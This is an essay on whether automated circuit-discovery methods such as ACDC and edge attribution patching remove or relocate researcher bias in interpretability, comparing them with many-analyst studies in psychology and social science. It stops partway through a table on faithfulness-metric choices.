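# Does automating interpretability remove researcher bias or relocate it?

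## What researchers choose when they explain a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A network such as a large language model learns its behaviour from data, and its designers never write down the steps it follows. Researchers try to recover those steps by measuring and altering the numbers inside the network while it runs. For years they did most of this by hand. They picked a behaviour, guessed which parts of the network might matter, and ran experiments on those parts. Algorithms now do much of the search for those parts, and language models acting as agents have begun to plan the experiments and write up the findings.

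Two careful researchers can study the same behaviour in the same model by hand and reach different explanations, because each made different reasonable choices along the way. Automation might solve this problem, or it might only move the choices to a place where readers are less likely to look, such as a default value in a configuration file. Judging which is true requires knowing what the choices are, and that requires knowing a little about how the methods work.

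### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP.

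Components never overwrite the residual stream. Each one reads it and adds its own output to it. So, apart from a rescaling step, the input to any component B is a sum:

$$\text{input to } B = \text{token embedding} + \text{output of } A_1 + \text{output of } A_2 + \dots$$

The embedding is the model's first encoding of the token, and the sum has one more term for each component before B. Circuit research depends on this sum because it lets a researcher change a single term, such as what A₂ passes to B, without changing what A₂ passes to anything else. Each connection like the one from A₂ to B is called an *edge*. A *circuit* is a subset of the components and edges that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour.

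Two small behaviours recur throughout this literature. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In the *Greater-Than* task, the prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and the model should continue with two digits above 17, because the end year must be later than the start year. GPT-2 small does well on both, and a program can check the answers, which partly explains their popularity.

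### Removing a signal and measuring the damage

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by *activation patching*, which needs a pair of prompts. The *clean* input elicits the behaviour. The *corrupted* input has the same length and grammar but lacks the relevant information. For IOI, it is a sentence with three different names, so no name repeats. For Greater-Than, it describes a war that began in 1501, so nearly any end year is late enough. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and stores what every component produces. The researcher then runs the model on the clean input, swaps in the stored value for one component or edge, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and measures how much the answer changes. If the preference for "Mary" falls sharply, the component was carrying information the answer depended on.

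Researchers choose both how to corrupt the input and which direction to patch in. Instead of using three unrelated names, they could change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Unrelated names remove the information about who appears twice, whereas the swap replaces it with the opposite information. Researchers could also patch in the other direction, by running the corrupted input and restoring clean values. The two directions can give different results when two heads do the same job and either alone is enough. Corrupting one head changes nothing because the other still does the job, but restoring one brings back the whole behaviour. A researcher would therefore call the same head irrelevant after corrupting it and sufficient after restoring it.

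*Ablation* means replacing a signal to delete its information, and it has three common versions. *Zero ablation* sets the signal to zero. This is simple, but the model may never have had a zero at that point in training, so it can break for reasons unrelated to the task. *Mean ablation* substitutes the signal's average over many prompts, which keeps whatever those prompts have in common. If the average is taken over IOI sentences only, a head's average output can still encode that a name comes next. *Resample ablation* uses the signal that the same component produced on another input, as patching from a corrupted prompt does. Resampled signals are realistic, but the result depends on which prompt the researcher draws.

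Then there is the question of what to measure. For IOI the common choice is the *logit difference*, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". For Greater-Than it's the total probability on endings above 17 minus the total on the other two-digit endings. Both ignore every token outside the task. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* takes in all of them. If the full model gives token x the probability P(x), and the altered model gives it Q(x), then

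$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they part. A full model that puts 90% on "Mary" and 10% on "John", set against an altered model that splits evenly, gives about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Now take a component that raises both names by the same amount, perhaps because it detects that some name is due. Removing it leaves the logit difference where it was and can move the KL divergence a great deal. Does it belong in the IOI circuit? That depends on whether "the behaviour" means picking the right name or predicting the next word, and nothing inside the model settles it.

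Once every edge has a score, someone has to draw a line. The *threshold* is the cut-off that decides which edges stay in the circuit. A strict one leaves a small circuit that a person can read, and a loose one leaves a larger circuit that usually tracks the model better. *Faithfulness* is the name for that tracking: how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when researchers ablate everything outside it. One common formula is

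$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where m is the chosen measure and "nothing" stands for the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 85%. It can go above 100%, because some components work against the right answer and the circuit does better without them. Note that the formula has an ablation and a measure built into it, so it inherits both of those choices.

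Researchers often compare two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edges in common score 0. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 score 60/140, or about 0.43, so circuits can share most of their edges and still have a middling index.

With three ablations, two measures, five thresholds and four sets of prompts to choose from, a careful researcher could run 120 versions of the analysis and defend most of them.

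### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists ran into this difficulty earlier. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called it *researcher degrees of freedom*, meaning the defensible choices an analyst can make between data and conclusion. To show how misleading these choices can be, they set out to demonstrate something false, that listening to a song can make people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then gave their birth date and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the average age was 20.1 in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other group, with p = .040. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment does nothing; psychologists conventionally count anything below .05 as significant.) The participants were real, the statistics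 were legitimate, and the write-up met the reporting standards of the day.

In the fuller account, the team had tested 34 people and dropped a third song from the report. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked ten other questions, including ones about political orientation and the square root of 100, and could have adjusted for several of the answers instead of father's age. Without any adjustment, p was .33.

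Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments on pure noise, with 15,000 samples for each scenario. A single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised that to 9.5%. Other freedoms, each used alone, gave 7.7% for adding ten more observations per group, 11.7% for controlling for gender, and 12.6% for dropping one of three conditions. A researcher who used all four freedoms would find a "significant" effect 60.7% of the time.

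The closest parallel to the circuit threshold in "False-Positive Psychology" is the cut-off for excluding reaction times. A look through about 30 published articles found cut-offs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds for "too fast" and from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds for "too slow." None of these is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them, including the one that happens to give the most favorable result.

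Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers' choices can bias a result without any cheating. Write T for a statistical test, y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). A researcher who tries many and reports the best computes T(y; φ_best(y)), which is fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute T(y; φ(y)): they run one test, but would have run a different one if the data had been different. Their example is an imagined study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it concerns health care or the military. The expected pattern might appear only among men, and the researcher could reason that men are more ideological. It might appear only among women, who could be more sensitive to context. Either result would have counted as support, so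 even a researcher who honestly ran a single analysis had many chances to find it. An interpretability researcher who gets a muddled circuit at one threshold and sensibly tries a stricter one is in the same position.

### One dataset, many analysts

Analysts' choices can affect results even when no one is trying to prove anything absurd. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same soccer records, covering 146,028 pairs of player and referee, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts'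 ratings of their work didn't readily explain the spread.

Brain imaging is a closer parallel to interpretability, because researchers there also put the raw signal through many processing steps before they can claim which part does what. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes a study in which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams scans of 108 people and asked them nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. The share of teams that answered yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3% depending on the question, according to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study. Teams mostly agreed on questions where the share was near either end of that range, but on five of the nine, between 22% and 37% said yes and the rest said no.

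In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. The estimates differed even in sign. Over half were not statistically significant, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The organisers had followed every step of each team's work, expecting this to explain why the answers differed, but it explained very little.

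Some of this disagreement may arise because analysts interpret the question differently. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, note that analysts without a fixed target may estimate different but defensible quantities, such as an odds ratio or a difference in risk. "Explain how the model does IOI" is at least as open to interpretation as the question about referees. Wide disagreement is not inevitable, however. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports 38 analyses of shared data from a technique that measures brain activity with light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven group-level hypotheses.

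### Running every version

If many analyses are defensible, researchers can run them all. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) calls a choice with two or more defensible options a *fork*, and one complete path through the forks a *specification*. A *multiverse analysis* runs every defensible specification and reports the whole spread of results. Researchers usually plot these results as a *specification curve*, which orders the estimates from smallest to largest and marks, beneath each one, the choices that produced it. Readers can then see whether all the negative estimates share a setting.

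Steegen and colleagues introduced the method by reanalysing a study that had claimed ovulation makes single women more liberal and married women more conservative. Gelman and Loken had already remarked that a similar story would have fitted the opposite pattern. When Steegen's group reran the analysis with every reasonable set of choices, the effect depended heavily on those choices, especially on who counted as "single", as Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*.

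Bell and colleagues then applied the method to neural networks. They examined a dispute about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The dispute was over whether the popular Adam does worse than stochastic gradient descent with momentum, an older method. They compared the two on an image classifier at 96 combinations of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and a small constant inside Adam. Gradient descent did better across a broad middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below that range and, with more uncertainty, above it. The learning rate accounted for almost all of the variation and the constant for almost none. Which optimizer was better therefore depended on the learning rate, and a paper that tested only one rate could have looked conclusive either way.

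With *pre-registration*, researchers publish their hypotheses, experiments and analysis plan before they run anything, so the data can't influence the plan. This prevents the problem Gelman and Loken write as T(y; φ(y)), where the choice of analysis φ depends on the data y. But as Bell and Kampman (2021) stress in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, the study still reports only one of many possible analyses, so readers can't tell whether a different plan would have led to a different answer. The obvious remedy is to pre-register a multiverse analysis, which runs many reasonable plans and reports all the results.

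Somebody still has to decide which specifications are defensible, and the spread of results narrows if they leave out an inconvenient one or widens if they include an unreasonable one. The other obstacle has been the amount of labour required, at least for studies that rely on people. Gao and Xiao estimate that one such study, in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses, took about 27 person-years.

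### Three things that go by the name of bias

People who say that automation removes bias, and people who deny it, often have different things in mind.

*Directional bias* pushes results toward an answer that somebody wants or expects. For example, a researcher might be sure that a certain head copies the name in IOI sentences, but find it missing from the circuit. The researcher then loosens the threshold only until the head appears. If the head had appeared with the original threshold, the researcher would not have changed it.

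Researchers can detect this by checking whether results follow the analysts' wishes. The immigration study made that possible because its organisers had asked participants beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked at 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams. Teams that favoured immigration estimated more positive effects than teams that opposed it, and five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But the raw gap was small and became large only after adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reply that a coding error had in effect dropped 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis, and that the effect loses significance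 once the error is corrected. They also ran 84 versions of the analysis. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes the critique, the effect was positive and significant in three of them, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

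The dispute is still open, but three out of 84 is weak evidence. Prior beliefs also didn't explain the results in the soccer study, so the many-analyst evidence for directional bias looks much weaker than the evidence that analysts simply disagree. The mechanism Borjas and Breznau propose still matters for interpretability, because automated tools have specifications too. In their account, researchers' preferences affect the results through the choice of specification, without anyone falsifying anything.

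*Preferences that a field shares* are harder to detect. Interpretability researchers like short prompts, one-token answers, and circuits small enough to draw. Suppose the model also tracks names through a route spread over hundreds of weak edges. Every team's threshold will remove that route, so the teams will agree with one another even though no one wanted to find a particular circuit. A many-analyst study would miss the problem because it can only detect disagreement. Finding it requires an outside check, such as a small model whose builders know the mechanism because they put it there.

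The remaining kind is *arbitrary variation*, which favours no result. For example, an edge might score 0.011 with one random draw of 100 corrupted prompts and 0.009 with another. If the threshold is 0.010, only the first circuit includes the edge. Over thousands of edges, such differences can produce a low Jaccard index between the two circuits even though no researcher preferred either one. Averaging over many draws reduces this variation, but it would not reduce a preference that all researchers share.

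### Does a rule remove the judgement or hold it?

The case for automation is that it replaces hundreds of small private judgements with a handful of public ones. Researchers who explore by hand test the heads that look interesting, and they tend to stop once they have a coherent story. An algorithm such as ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold, applies one rule to every edge, including edges that nobody would have thought to check. Anyone with the same code, settings and random seed can rerun it and should get the same circuit. In work by hand, φ(y) exists mostly in the researcher's memory, and often the researcher doesn't remember it either. An automated pipeline can't run until someone has written φ down, so anyone who distrusts a setting can change it and see how the result changes. A computer can then run the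 120 versions of the IOI analysis, which would otherwise take 120 research teams.

In an automated pipeline, someone still picks the task, prompts, corruption, ablation, measure and threshold, and each choice affects every edge. A badly chosen ablation therefore biases the entire circuit, whereas a person who misjudges one head by hand gets only that head wrong. Applying the same rule to every edge doesn't make the rule neutral. If the task is to choose between two names, for example, scoring by logit difference misses every component that raises both names' logits equally. Rerunning the pipeline reproduces these choices along with the result. Quick reruns also let a researcher try many versions and report the most appealing circuit, which readers may trust more than one found by hand because a machine produced it. If developers tune a tool's defaults until it recovers circuits that people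 had already found, they make those people's judgements the standard of success. When the analyst is itself a language model, someone must also choose the instructions in its prompt.

The two positions predict different things. If automation removes bias, different defensible settings should produce roughly the same circuit, with high Jaccard indices and stable faithfulness. People who hope for different answers should get the same one from the same tool, and the tool should find the right mechanism in models where it is already known. If automation relocates bias, circuits should change when someone alters a setting that papers seldom justify, and most of the change should trace back to one or two such settings, as it did to the learning rate in the dispute over optimizers. It would be worse if results varied with the operator's hopes, because that would mean directional bias had persisted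 despite automation.

Two circuits can differ in many edges and still perform the same computation, so a low Jaccard index alone doesn't settle the question. Each side may also be right about a different kind of bias. A fixed rule could stop a researcher from steering the analysis toward a favourite head but leave the field's preferences for certain prompts and thresholds unchanged.

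## ACDC: automating one step of the circuit search

By 2023 researchers had worked out several circuits by hand, including those for IOI and Greater-Than. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that this work had in common. First, the researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that bring it out, and chooses a metric for how well the model performs it. Second, the researcher decides which parts to study, such as whole attention heads, single neurons, or each head at each position in the sentence, which turns the model into a graph of components and edges. Third, the researcher patches the edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference.

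People usually repeated this loop several times, with slightly different prompts or parts, until the explanation satisfied them. This is a loose stopping rule, and Simmons and colleagues' simulations show that such rules can increase false positives.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates only the patching. A person still does everything before that step and must then work out what the surviving components do. Three years later, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that newer algorithms increasingly automate the search for a circuit, but that explaining the circuit still largely requires human analysis.

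### The algorithm, line by line

G is the full graph, and H is the circuit at a given point in the run. To evaluate H, ACDC runs the model on a clean prompt but gives every edge outside H the value it had on the corrupted prompt. D(H) is the KL divergence between G's predictions and H's, averaged over the prompts. The user supplies a threshold τ, and the run goes as follows.

1. Set H equal to G. Nothing is missing yet, so D(H) = 0.
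2. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first component and go through the edges that lead into it, in a fixed order.
4. For each edge, make a trial circuit H′ that lacks only that edge, and compute D(H′).
5. If D(H′) − D(H) < τ, discard the edge for good, so that H′ becomes the new H. Otherwise keep the edge.
6. Move on to the next component, and stop when none is left. Whatever remains in H is the circuit.

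Step 5 compares the trial circuit with the current H, not with the full model, so τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence but not the total increase. With τ at 0.01, ACDC would remove twenty edges that each add 0.009, and the divergence would reach 0.18. ACDC also tests each edge after removing others, so the result can depend on the order of removal.

### Two edges that do the same job

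Suppose two heads, A₁ and A₂, both pass the repeated name to a third head, B, which needs it from only one of them. Removing either head's edge to B alone raises the divergence by 0.005, and removing both edges raises it to 0.3. Suppose also that τ is 0.01.

If ACDC tests A₁ first, removing its edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.005. This increase is below the threshold, so ACDC removes the edge. Removing the edge from A₂ would then raise the divergence by 0.295, to 0.3, so ACDC keeps that edge. In the opposite order, ACDC keeps the edge from A₁ and removes the one from A₂. Both circuits have a divergence of 0.005, so faithfulness scores can't be used to distinguish them, but their Jaccard index on these two edges is 0. A researcher who ran only one order would report that one head supplies the name and the other plays no part.

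Changing τ changes the answer again:

| Threshold τ | Edges that survive |
|---|---|
| 0.005 or lower | Both |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.295 | One, and the order settles which |
| Above 0.295 | Neither |

A low enough threshold would solve the problem here, but it would also keep every edge elsewhere in the model whose removal worsens the metric by slightly more than 0.005, and the circuit might become too large to read.

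Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this kind of redundancy and confirmed that ACDC keeps only one of the two edges. They list the order as a hyperparameter, a setting the user picks before the run. Their default goes from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. For induction, a task in which the model continues a sequence it has already seen (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"), they instead took the heads in increasing order and got better results.

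Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this structure an OR gate and found it in real circuits too. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads that earlier work had assigned the same function, as expected of backups. To find both edges of an OR gate, they restore clean values in a corrupted run. This can miss edges that work only in combination, so they also patch in the usual direction. They ran ACDC with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, patching in both directions lowered that count by 127 on average. Faithfulness barely changed, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would not have noticed the missing backups.

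Order effects are arbitrary variation, since nobody has a reason to prefer A₁ to A₂. Fixing the order makes runs repeatable, but the choice between the two is still arbitrary, and it is now the same every time. By default, ACDC tests later layers first, and it removes whichever of two duplicates it tests first. If two heads in different layers are exact substitutes, the one in the earlier layer will always survive.

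### What the user still sets

The paper's showcase circuits for IOI and Greater-Than came from runs with these settings:

| Setting | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | 50 sentences from one template | 100 sentences from an earlier study |
| Corrupted prompts | Three unrelated names | Start year ending in 01 |
| Value for removed edges | From the corrupted prompt | From the corrupted prompt |
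| Metric | KL divergence | Probability difference |
| Graph | Whole heads and MLPs | Heads split in three, and MLPs |
| Threshold τ | 0.0575 | 0.01585 |
| Order | Later layers first | Later layers first |

The choice of graph is easy to overlook. An attention head uses its input in three ways: the *query* and *key* determine which earlier tokens the head copies from, and the *value* determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has about 11,600 edges if each head counts as having one input, and about 32,500 if the three inputs count separately. Computing a Jaccard index between circuits from the two graphs requires first converting one into the other.

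The two thresholds aren't comparable either, because one is measured in KL divergence and the other in probability. Neither follows from a theory of how much an edge must matter to count as part of a mechanism.

### The results and the warnings

On Greater-Than, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, it selected nine heads, all among the 26 in the human circuit. This precision is impressive, but ACDC found only about a quarter of the 262 edges in the human circuit for Greater-Than.

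Results at a single threshold can make a method look better or worse than it is, so Conmy and colleagues also swept τ over a range. At each value they computed the share of the reference circuit's edges that ACDC found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. They drew the curve pessimistically between tested thresholds, so gaps in the sweep lower the AUC.

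They repeated this with two metrics and two ablations. Besides IOI and Greater-Than, the tasks included completing the documentation of a Python function ("docstring") and two programs that a compiler called tracr had turned into small transformers. For the tracr models the right circuit is known, because the compiler put it there. These are ACDC's scores:

| Task | Corrupted values, KL | Corrupted values, task metric | Zeros, KL | Zeros, task metric |
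|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| tracr, proportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| tracr, reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

The score on Docstring hardly changes. On IOI, just replacing KL divergence with logit difference lowers the score from 0.869 to 0.589. This is partly because an algorithm designed to keep the logit difference high removes the heads that work against the right answer. Some circuits in the study had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. These circuits do the task better than the model does, so they describe it poorly.

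The 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than came from a run that used probability difference, the metric that scores 0.461 over the whole sweep. The two results are compatible because everything ACDC kept at a strict threshold was in the human circuit, but loosening the threshold evidently brought in many edges that weren't. The paper reports the 68 edges in the abstract and the 0.461 in an appendix.

The type of ablation matters just as much, and none is best everywhere. Ablating with zeros recovers both tracr circuits perfectly, whereas using corrupted values does badly on one and very badly on the other. On IOI, corrupted values do better. A developer who chose the default by testing on models with a known mechanism would pick zeros, then score 0.539 on IOI instead of 0.869. Conmy and colleagues conclude that the methods are very sensitive to the corrupted distribution and that ACDC "is not robust".

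### Grading an algorithm against people

The scores for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring all treat a circuit that people found as the right answer. This is an awkward way to evaluate an algorithm if the hope is that it will escape people's judgement. A real edge that people overlooked counts as a false positive when ACDC finds it, and an edge they included by mistake counts as a miss when ACDC leaves it out.

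The reference circuits are also less reliable than their exact edge counts suggest. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges because Conmy and colleagues started from a published diagram that links groups of heads and connected every head in one group to every head in the next. It reaches a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. For Greater-Than, they included only some of the connections into the middle-layer heads, which they call a compromise, because the full set would have made up more than half of the circuit.

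When Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to 0.00398 on IOI, ACDC selected 443 edges. The resulting circuit included heads that work against the right answer, which people had already found, and several heads that people had not found. Conmy and colleagues call the additional heads extraneous. They may be, but the human analysts could equally have missed them, and comparing the circuit with the human one can't show which. The docstring task gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. There, ACDC selected a head that the human analysts had at first left out and later added because it improved their circuit. It also left out two heads that they had included but that turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts.

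The circularity also affects the defaults. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence partly because it recovers circuits that researchers had found with other metrics. That is a sensible reason to trust a new tool, but later users who adopt the setting also inherit those researchers' preferences.

Researchers can test a circuit-finding algorithm without a circuit found by humans by scrambling the model's weights so that the model can no longer do the task, then checking whether the algorithm still "finds" a circuit. On induction, ACDC was less prone to this than the two older pruning methods that Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison. This is better evidence for ACDC than agreement with human-found circuits, but it shows only that ACDC responds to something real in the trained model, not that it finds all of it.

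### Gradients in place of patches

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests. Its IOI showcase took eight minutes on a data-centre chip, but some larger runs took hours, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the patching with an estimate. Their method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), scores an edge e as

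$$\text{score}(e) = (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

where L is the metric. The gradient on the right is the rate at which L changes as the edge's signal starts to move, and the bracket is how far patching would move it. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield scores for every edge at once. EAP averages the scores over pairs of prompts, ignores their sign, and keeps the k highest.

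EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so the order of testing no longer matters. The researcher sets the number k instead of τ. The choice of metric is narrower, because EAP can't use KL divergence, the metric that ACDC's developers recommend. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero.

Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated weakly with the effects of real patching on the docstring task (R² = 0.27). EAP nevertheless matched the human circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Perhaps a rough ranking is good enough, or perhaps the human circuits are too coarse to expose the errors. Syed and colleagues warn that human circuits are imperfect, and that this kind of grading is impossible for a task nobody yet understands.

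Later work supports the more worrying reading. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the human IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail at the task if a few crucial edges are missing.

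Their own method, EAP-IG, adds *integrated gradients*, an older technique for working out which inputs a network relies on. It takes the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one and averages the results:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here z and z′ are the clean and corrupted inputs, z_u and z′_u are the corresponding outputs of component u, m is the number of steps, and ∇ᵥ is the gradient with respect to the input of component v. With m = 1, the formula reduces to EAP.

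An OR gate shows how ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG differ. Its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and both signals are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 1 if either signal is on. ACDC keeps one of the two edges. EAP scores both edges 0 and drops them, because the output's slope with respect to each signal is zero at the clean input. EAP-IG uses slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If both signals grow in proportion along that path, then with five steps the slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each edge scores 0.4 in size. With three steps, each would score 0.33.

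Patching either edge alone would have no effect, so EAP's 0 is the correct estimate of that effect and EAP-IG's 0.4 is wrong. This fits what Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of patching more accurately than EAP, but its circuits were at least as faithful on all six tasks.

EAP-IG works with KL divergence, so the user must again choose a metric, as well as set m and decide how to turn scores into a circuit. Taking the top n edges can leave components with no inputs or no outputs, and Hanna and colleagues prune these. They prefer a greedy search that starts at the output and keeps adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. Even so, on a subject-verb agreement task, pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

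Each refinement since then has added its own settings. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team noticed that some edges score positive on some prompts and negative on others. The team resampled the prompts, dropped edges whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed proportion of the circuit for positive edges. Another team averaged the scores of several methods, after also trying a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in gradient scores to nonlinearity in how the rest of the network processes a component's output. They flag unreliable scores and correct them with a second-order term, which cut the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter model. The user chooses the cut-off for flagging and K, the number of steps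 in the correction.

Some of these settings are more troubling than others. Zhang and Wang prove that, for reasonably smooth networks, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with 1/K², so a larger K brings the estimate closer to the true effect of patching, though it takes more computing time. The m in EAP-IG behaves similarly. Hanna and colleagues got an unfaithful Greater-Than circuit with two steps, but similar, high faithfulness with every larger number they tried. A researcher can therefore raise K or m until the result stops changing. This doesn't work for the corrupted prompt or the metric, because changing either one changes the question being asked.

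The size of the circuit falls in between. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which one version of EAP-IG did best on average, avoids choosing a threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and taking the area under the curve. That works for comparing methods, but anyone who wants to draw and explain a particular circuit must still choose its size.

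### Who chooses the variables?

Some critics think no algorithm of this kind could remove the researcher's judgement, because causal methods test relations between variables and someone has to define the variables first. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether obesity causes early death. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight changes, since losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness have different effects.

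Suppose a researcher reports that a certain attention head makes a model truthful. "Truthful" might mean that the model's statements are correct, or that they match what the model internally represents as correct. Each definition calls for different clean and corrupted prompts, and ACDC would return a circuit for either. Neither circuit could show which definition was right, because each run takes its definition as given. Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted input defines the task "to a large extent". If it replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than producing the right name. Each run also takes the parts of the graph as given, so the circuit can't show whether those parts were the right ones either. Mueller and colleagues describe what the basic units of analysis should be as hotly debated.

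Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that causal inference specifies what counts as a valid mapping from a model's activations to higher-level concepts, and what data or assumptions a researcher needs to establish one. If so, some choices of variable are wrong, and experiments can show it. This rules out many choices, but two definitions of truthfulness could both meet the standard, and the theory wouldn't determine which one the researcher should care about.

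A more modest reply is that the choice is subjective, but a stated choice can at least be criticised. For example, the right metric isn't obvious for *anchoring*, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) states its metric and checks that it tracks the behaviour before using it to search for a circuit. ACDC's record supports this reply, since the drop from 0.869 to 0.589 came to light only because the metric was a setting that its developers could change. But stating the settings doesn't ensure that anyone will vary the ones that matter. Conmy and colleagues tried several metrics and two ablations on IOI, but all 50 of their prompts came from a single sentence template.

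## Scoring a circuit: how the ablation method changes the verdict

Once researchers have a circuit, whether from ACDC or from months of work by hand, they still have to show that it does what the full model does. The usual evidence is a faithfulness score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much of such a score reflects the circuit and how much reflects the test. They identified six choices that define the test:

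| Choice | What the researcher decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLPs; heads split into query, key and value; single neurons; learned features |
| Component | What to replace | A part's whole output (a node); one edge; a whole path from input to output (a branch) |
| Value | What to put there instead | Zeros; a mean; the signal from another prompt; noise |
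| Token positions | Where in the sentence to do it | Everywhere; only where the circuit specifies |
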